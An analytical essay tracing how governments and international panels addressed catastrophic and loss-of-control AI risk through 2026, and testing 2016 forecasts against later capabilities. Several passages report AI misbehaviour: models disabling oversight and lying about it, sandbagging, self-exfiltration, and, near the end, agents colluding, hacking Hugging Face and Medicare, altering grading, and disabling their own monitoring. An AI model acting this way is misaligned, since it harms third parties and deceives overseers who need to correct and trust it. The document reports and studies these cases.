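The full Action Plan says more about safety than this summary suggests. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular answer. It calls for research on understanding, controlling and strengthening AI systems, because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake, such as in defence. NSCAI made a similar argument in 2021, saying that nobody would adopt unreliable AI. The plan also calls for federal experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks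 or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It does not discuss human extinction.

Misuse thus remained an official concern after existential risk had ceased to be one. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 follows the same pattern. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order mainly concerns cybersecurity. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order tells agencies to strengthen federal defences, use more AI tools to protect computer systems and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime.

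The executive order also sets up a voluntary framework for the secure release of frontier models. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require developers to seek a licence or approval. The House of Lords committee had warned two years earlier against relying on this kind of arrangement.

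The administration's thinking about war moved further from NSCAI's. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, names AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and space. Its list of work to protect the homeland covers borders, nuclear forces, missile defence, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not AI systems that escape human control.

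In its 2026 strategy, the White House wrote that military uses of advanced technology "compress decision timescales", leaving commanders less time to think. NSCAI had treated this as a possible cause of accidental war, but the White House listed it among the reasons for the United States to move decisively and keep its technological advantage. Officials here treated speed as a feature of the competition rather than as a danger, though rules about human control may exist elsewhere in military policy.

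In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026), Stan found the same preference for speed in the strategy's advice on buying equipment, which says agencies should try faster methods that "may involve higher-risk but offer high potential reward". Stan also reported that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan, so the strategy was not the administration's final statement on AI.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term became the preferred name in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

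In 2016 the White House used "superintelligent" for hypothetical machines far beyond human ability. Ten years later the word covered every AI system a federal agency might buy, including a program that sorts letters. Most uses of the word in federal documents after September 2026 will therefore not be signs of concern about superintelligence.

On the same day, Trump said that he and leaders of AI companies had signed an accord. It provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. External reviews would go further than anything the White House asked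 of companies in 2016. How much they reduce the risk depends on who conducts them and what happens when a model fails, and a firm that reviews its own models has a reason to be lenient.

### The British position in 2025 and 2026

The British government also began to put more emphasis on growth. In January 2025 it backed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which focused on computing power, data and wider use of AI. This was roughly the rebalancing the Lords had asked for a year earlier. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

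The institute continued to work on loss of control after its name changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes tests of the skills models would need to copy themselves to other computers. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Models also succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

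The 2018 Lords committee relied on testimony and written submissions, while the institute could measure what existing systems did. Its self-replication tests took place in simplified conditions, and the institute thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. The results are evidence that models were gaining some of the abilities an escape would require, but they provide little evidence of whether a model would try to escape or whether its developer would fail to stop it.

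## How far has the change spread?

Since Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dozens of governments have signed or helped to review documents that discuss catastrophic harm from AI. An international report on AI safety also began with the summit, and the British institute that tested models for self-replication hosted its secretariat. The change has spread less widely than the number of governments suggests, because the same few scientists led much of the international work, and American state governments have written very little about the subject.

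### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In it, they said that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

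The Bletchley signatories said it was urgent to understand the risks and act on them. Unlike the White House in 2016, they did not mention extinction. They also gave no probability or date.

The governments that signed also promised little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, which could differ between countries, so a government could sign without changing any law. The text covered fairness, privacy, health and education too, which made it easy for governments with other priorities to join.

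### Loss of control in three editions of one report

A scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, was meant to provide the shared understanding. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations (UN) nominated experts to advise on the text. Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the 2016 White House report, was a senior adviser for the first two editions.

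The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control.

Much of their evidence about future systems was theoretical. In 2016, MIRI had sent the White House Stuart Russell's argument that a capable agent would gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some mathematical models support this argument, but the writers noted that most of these models assume a goal chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what a real system pursues. The problems seen in working systems were milder. For example, chatbots changed their stated views to agree with users, who then rated the chatbots more highly.

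The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), explained in more detail how a system might acquire the wrong goal. In one study, people with too little time judged an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location.

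The 2025 edition listed the marginalisation or extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes of losing control of AI. It also acknowledged that researchers had described the path to a catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and that experts disagreed more about the probability of losing control than about many other AI risks.

The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited more experiments on language models. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about this. Some models scored unusually low on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

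The White House report gave no reason why a machine would act against people's wishes, and these experiments provide one. But researchers designed the situations to elicit such behaviour, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require three things together: a system with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and people who deploy it where it can do damage. They concluded that existing systems still lacked the abilities.

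That conclusion was the same in all three editions, although the evidence had changed a great deal. The 2026 edition used only evidence from before December 2025, when AI agents still lost track of long tasks, so the conclusion describes systems that are no longer the latest.

### Misuse in the same three editions

The evidence on biological weapons changed more clearly. The 2024 report said it was unclear whether AI gave an attacker more help than the internet did, and that no known study had tested this for practical laboratory work. The January 2025 edition reported that one system's plans for producing biological weapons had sometimes been better than those of experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models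 would help a novice make a biological weapon.

To build a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a good plan. The 2026 edition still could not say how far these obstacles would hold people back. Some of the relevant research is classified, as the 2025 edition noted, so outsiders cannot fully check an official assessment of this risk.

Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2026 edition that criminals and groups associated with states were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more, because a company can use the same agent to find and fix its own vulnerabilities.

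### Disagreement and the "evidence dilemma"

The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views", where members of the advisory panel could record objections that discussion had not resolved. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, is named on it. He found the general tone "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, despite the report's statement that the future of AI was not fixed, and that the report would then have less influence on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover education, democracy and human rights assessments.

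One objection from such a large panel does not mean that everyone else agreed with the text. Members could keep minor reservations to themselves, and the 2026 edition states that the panel gave only technical feedback. The main disagreement is in the chapters on loss of control, which some experts thought implausible, some thought likely, and others thought fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The interim edition warned that expert opinion "cannot replace" research.

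The 2025 International AI Safety Report also described the choice governments face while experts disagree, which it called an "evidence dilemma". If officials act on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve so suddenly that they are unprepared or can no longer prevent the harm. One partial solution is for a government or company to decide in advance what it will do if a test reveals a dangerous ability. The White House's 2016 recommendations on milestones did not include planning a response in advance.

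Evidence about AI can become outdated quickly. Writing on the report finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had thought was out of reach until recently.

The 2026 edition devotes a larger share of its chapters on risk to catastrophic harm, partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a new UN panel would cover broader concerns. The larger share is therefore weak evidence that the experts had become more worried.

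### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its members' terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. In February 2026 the assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

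The panel released its first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the panel plans to publish shorter briefs as the technology develops (United Nations, 2026).

The members warned in their summary that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One example they gave was that people with little skill might use AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology. They also wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions was accumulating. They expected agents to become able to do programming tasks that take people days or weeks, if progress continued at its recent rate.

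The summary does not mention extinction or estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, called the risks "to our species" too high in the press release. The report reflects only the "broad consensus" of the members, who did not have to endorse every point.

The panel's account of the evidence dilemma is also more one-sided than the earlier one. The panel wrote that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that the evidence may come too late. It left out the danger of acting too early on measures that do not work, and without that danger the dilemma becomes an argument for acting soon.

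The UN panel shares contributors with the international safety reports, so it is not a separate confirmation of them. Bengio is the panel's other co-chair, and at least four more members, including Hoda Heidari and Balaraman Ravindran, had written for the earlier reports or advised on them. The conclusions that the panel and the reports share may well be right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had no members in common.

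Official support also shrank in the United States. A Commerce Department official was on the advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions of the international safety report, but the United States is not on the list of nominating countries in the 2026 edition. That edition appeared in the same month that the United States voted against the UN panel. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but in a personal capacity.

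### China

Chinese officials wrote about keeping AI under control well before Bletchley, but they had different dangers in mind. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and told officials to focus mainly on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Like NSCAI, it treated AI mainly as a source of national strength, and it aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

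China described the danger more specifically in September 2024, when its national standards committee for cybersecurity published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. That risk is much closer to what safety researchers mean by loss of control than anything in NSCAI's proposals on weapons. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the previous year and had an expert on the advisory panel for Bengio's reports, so its officials knew the international debate.

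In November 2026, four months after the UN panel's preliminary report, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, there were already signs that frontier models could escape human constraints, and an intelligence explosion might threaten humanity's survival. In 2016, the White House had doubted the prospect of such an explosion. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the same month as the essay, reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

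An essay in a party journal shows which ideas the leadership is willing to publish, but it does not bind companies or fund research. This essay is about global governance, so its editors may also have been thinking of China's diplomacy. The 2024 framework was not a law, but it is better evidence of a policy change because officials wrote it as guidance for developers and users.

### The EU's code of practice

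The scientific reports make no policy recommendations, by design, so they can't be tested as the early reports were on whether any recommendation depends on catastrophic risk. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, can be tested this way because it consists of commitments for companies.

The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024, which has special rules for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and it presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The international safety reports use the same term for the effects of using AI throughout society, such as unemployment.

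Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, which includes being unable to correct a model or shut it down

A company has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, and hold it back if the risk is too high. Loss of control is assessed separately only because there is concern about it. This is a substantial change from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which gave long-term concerns only a short passage.

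Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. The code leaves companies to do most of the risk assessment themselves, and a company under pressure to release a model may underestimate its risks.

### The American states

The change is hardest to find in the reports of American state governments. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for committees that state legislatures or governors had set up to study AI. They searched up to 64 phrases per state and checked the first ten results for each. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report.

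The researchers then compared these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. They counted every explicit mention of a risk, however short. One researcher matched the risks to the categories and discussed some cases with colleagues.

None of the 18 state reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, compared with 48% of the documents behind the database. This result is fairly robust, because even a single sentence on the subject would have counted. Half of the state reports mentioned AI that works less well for some groups of people, and half mentioned a lack of transparency.

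Migineishvili and colleagues give the figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 13% in their text but 16% in their table. No whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%, but three out of 18 is 16.7%, so the correct number is probably three. Even that may overstate the attention to catastrophe, because a report that mentioned only ordinary hacking would fall into the same category.

The committees' aims explain their omission of the largest dangers better than timing does. Vermont's report dates from 2020, but the other 17 came from committees formed in 2023 or 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 18 committees wanted to govern AI responsibly, 11 wanted economic growth and 10 wanted better government services. States do not command armies or negotiate treaties, so members may have left the largest dangers to Washington. They could still have considered an attack on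 a state's power grid or hospitals, which state officials would have to deal with.

The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, and only three represented civic groups. Across all the states, committees discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks.

States have also acted outside these committees. In September 2025 California passed a law on frontier AI that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it covers models that evade their developer's control. Legislators there took up the subject within two years of California's report in the study, which dates from 2023.

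### Can counts show a trend?

Researchers could in principle measure how far the change has spread by counting how many policy documents mentioned catastrophic risk before 2021 and how many do now. Several teams counted what early documents covered, but they were studying ethical principles rather than catastrophic risk.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, gathered 84 guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Sixty of the guidelines called for AI to avoid harm. That principle covers everything from general calls for safety to warnings about cyberwarfare, so the total does not show how many guidelines addressed catastrophic risk.

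*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) found a theme of human control in 69% of 36 prominent documents. That theme includes a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, such as a refused loan. A bank could grant that right without considering whether AI might escape human control.

In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff and colleagues examined 112 documents from 2016 to mid-2019 and recorded how deeply each one discussed 25 topics. Their main finding was that public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did. Migineishvili and colleagues borrowed this scoring method for the benefits and risks of AI in each sector, but used simple mentions for the comparison with the risk database.

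| Collection | Documents | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 ethics guidelines | Avoiding harm | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 sets of principles | Human control of technology | 69% |
| AI Risk Repository, March 2025 version | 65 documents that classify risks | AI pursuing its own goals | 48% |
| Migineishvili and colleagues | 18 state committee reports | AI pursuing its own goals | 0% |

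The documents and categories in the table differ from row to row, so the apparent sharp fall in concern about control after 2020 is not evidence of a real one. The 65 documents in the risk database are also a poor guide to official opinion. Most come from researchers, and all were chosen because they classify risks, so they mention more risks than a committee report on state services would.

A fair count would need one team to apply the same categories to similar documents from both periods. State committee reports cannot provide the earlier documents, because only Vermont's dates from before 2021.

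## Did the early reports' forecasts hold up?

The main forecast in the baseline reports was that human-level general AI was very unlikely within 20 years. That period ends in October 2036, so it is too early to judge the forecast. It was probably too confident even when the White House made it, because the same report cited a survey that implied odds of roughly one in three. By December 2026, AI had passed two of the three kinds of milestone that researchers had told the White House to watch for.

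These are the forecasts that have a date or imply one.

| Forecast | Who made it | When people can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will match or beat people at more and more tasks | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Now |
| Human-level general AI is "very unlikely" within 20 years | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | October 2036 |
| General AI will arrive between 2030 and centuries from now | Experts cited by the council, 2016 | From 2030 |
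| AI will appear in malicious software within five to ten years | Mark Briers, witness to the House of Lords committee, 2017 | 2022 to 2027 |
| China could lead the world in AI within ten years | NSCAI, 2021 | 2031 |
| Breakthroughs in general AI are decades away | NSCAI's draft report, 2021 | 2041 or later |

The forecasts that people can already check have held up well. Machines now beat people at many more tasks than in 2016. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, much as Briers had expected.

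The House of Lords committee said in 2018 that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. The remark described the past, so it gave no date to test it against, but it looks weaker in hindsight. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind later language models, in June 2017, four months before the committee's first hearing. NSCAI admitted in 2021 that hardly anyone at the time had foreseen the advances in language processing that followed.

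### Was general AI "very unlikely" by 2036?

The covering letter to the 2016 report described human-level AI by 2036 as "very unlikely." Later in the report, the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half the respondents thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. For both the letter and those respondents to be right, the probability would have to rise from very low by 2036 to at least 50% by 2040.

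*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people approached, 170 replied. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming no major disruption to science. Their answers can be used to estimate how likely they thought it was that one would exist by 2036.

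Across all respondents, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, it gains 40 percentage points in 18 years. By 2036, 14 of those years have passed:

10% + 40% × (14 ÷ 18) ≈ 41%

The same calculation gives lower figures for some of the groups.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | Estimate for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
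| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |

This method is crude because the straight line is arbitrary and the median answers to two separate questions are not one person's forecast. The shape of the line has a limited effect, however. If the chance of a breakthrough were instead the same every year, the estimates would be 43% for all respondents and 31% for the most-cited authors. Any curve through the two points must give an estimate between 10% and 50%, because the chance that something has already happened cannot fall as time passes.

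The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. People at the general AI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and they were committed to the view that the field should pursue general AI. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted several of the conferences they surveyed. The 100 most-cited authors are probably a better guide, but only 29 replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

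Other groups had given very different answers. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 100 of 123 participants said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The council's definition of general AI, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks, falls between the two in difficulty.

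Even allowing generously for all this, "very unlikely" is hard to justify from the survey. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fixed scale defines "very unlikely" as a chance of at most 10%. The median respondent expected the chance to reach 10% by 2022.

The council had a reason to distrust the experts. It cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI about 20 years ahead. Every such prediction whose date had passed had been wrong. But the council also cited a study which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. That finding is as much a reason to doubt the council's "very unlikely" as the experts' date of 2040. The evidence supported saying that nobody knew when general AI would arrive, and the council's footnote, which gave a range from 2030 to centuries, was closer to this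 than its covering letter.

### The milestones of 2016

The council had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Their answers fell into three types, each based on a different idea of how the field would advance.

Some researchers expected narrow AI systems to broaden gradually until a single system could handle many loosely defined tasks. Their example was a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. No robot had done this by December 2026.

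Progress on computer-based work has been much faster. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave Anthropic's newest public model several loosely worded jobs. Asked to start a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about forthcoming public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said he would have been impressed if a team of his business students had done this. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and the model estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%.

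In another test, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish, and the model detected neither problem. He concluded that it was "almost" AGI, which he defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He deliberately left out physical work and dealing with other people, so his definition is easier to meet than the council's. One person's trials are weak evidence of how reliably a model works, but they show how broad and vague a task AI can now handle. On that basis, AI has partly met the milestone.

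**One method replacing many.** A single method would meet this kind of milestone if it covered several areas that each needed a separate method in 2016. Large language models have done so, and the same basic approach now also produces mathematical proofs and descriptions of pictures.

When Müller and Bostrom asked experts which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% chose cognitive science, the most popular answer. Fewer chose the three that later systems depended on together: neural networks (about 40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%).

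**Transfer learning** means using what a system has learned on one task to learn another much faster. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly picks up Chinese to French, or writing poetry in Russian. Part of this came within about a month of the report. In November 2016, Google researchers described a system that had learned to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, and could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish without having seen an example. Modern language models can also write poetry in Russian and many other languages without separate training for it.

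By 2021 NSCAI had evidence of this kind of transfer. It cited the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where "few-shot" means picking up a new task from a few examples. But a footnote in the same chapter lists limits of machine learning, including that systems "lack generalization to other related problems" and need large amounts of labelled data. GPT-3 had learned mainly from ordinary unlabelled text. The footnote fairly described most systems in use in 2021, but not the direction in which the field was moving.

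AI had reached two of the three milestones on this list by about 2023. General AI did not follow immediately, so the milestones were imperfect signs, but they were still useful because they came before the rapid gains of the next three years.

### Did anyone keep watch?

In Recommendations 10 to 12, the National Science and Technology Council asked officials and companies to track these milestones. Its AI subcommittee was to report regularly to senior officials and update the list as expert opinion changed.

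It is hard to tell how much of this happened, because the reports were meant for officials and the subcommittee only had to "consider" informing the public. The administration that asked for the reports left office three months later, and no regular public report on milestones appears to have followed.

The government later adopted parts of the idea. NSCAI studied China's progress closely. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to share the results of safety tests. The order made compulsory the kind of updates that the council had wanted from industry. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the framework he set up in June 2026 for releasing frontier models is voluntary.

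Much of the public monitoring now comes from private organisations. The nonprofit METR tests what AI models can do, and the research group Epoch AI tracks the industry and runs its own tests. Both depend partly on what companies let them see, so the secrecy that the council feared in 2016 is a problem for them too. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the study as "heavily redacted".

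### What AI could do by December 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR determines a task's length by timing skilled people on it. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take those people ten hours. This does not mean that the model works for ten hours or can replace someone for a day.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

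This pace surprised people who study it professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but METR had changed its tasks in between, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Measurement has also become less precise. METR had few tasks long enough to test the 12-hour model, so its plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours.

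Mathematics has changed even more abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI that November.

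In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a Japanese edition of an article warning readers against AI companies' hype, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the mathematical results announced that summer were less novel than they looked. That objection does not hold for the autumn results, which include solutions to problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

Mathematics suits the trial-and-error training that has driven recent progress because a proof is either valid or not. The gains are smaller where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were still improving at tasks that require judgment, since their newest designs were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier had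 been clearly below it.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested the models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise in November with six models, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

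Hong and colleagues gave several reasons why benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are easy to mark, and they set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not from people. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test. The Epoch trials avoid most of these faults, but they cover the work of one small research group.

Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Tasks on which the agents succeeded almost half the time were thus far shorter than METR's 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that, at a stricter 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from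 METR's measure were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may be because office tasks depend on context that a test can supply in its instructions.

Forecasters looking at this evidence disagree by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel on when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

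Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They meant the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They had shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

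The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because AI might take over AI research, where developers can check much of the work by running it, long before it outdoes the best lawyers, managers and teachers. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. But its members knew about language models and METR's earlier results, and half of them still expected AI to take at least another 24 years to outdo the best people at every desk job.

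The 2050 date offers little support for the White House's forecast. An expert who gives 2050 as a median thinks the odds are even by then, and may still see a sizeable chance by 2036. The panel was also judging a higher standard than the 2016 letter, which required only intelligence "comparable to or exceeding" that of humans. On the evidence of late 2026, general AI by 2036 is uncertain, and few people who measure AI would now call it very unlikely.

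### From the cleaning robot to Hugging Face

The council's account of how AI might fail has held up better than its forecast. Its clearest example of failure was reward hacking, such as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera. In July 2026, the agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test did something similar on a much larger scale.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test, more than stealing the answers. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the settings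 of an evaluation and obtained private grading code.

Much like the cleaning robot, the agents worked on the way people measure the job instead of the job itself. But they harmed a company that had no part in the test, while the robot only leaves its owner with a dirty floor. The agents were also hundreds of programs from one company working together, unlike the robot, which works alone. NSCAI had warned in 2021 that machines might interact in untested ways, but it was thinking of enemy weapons meeting on a battlefield.

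Other incidents in 2026 resemble the problem the council listed as scalable oversight, in which people cannot check everything a system does. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

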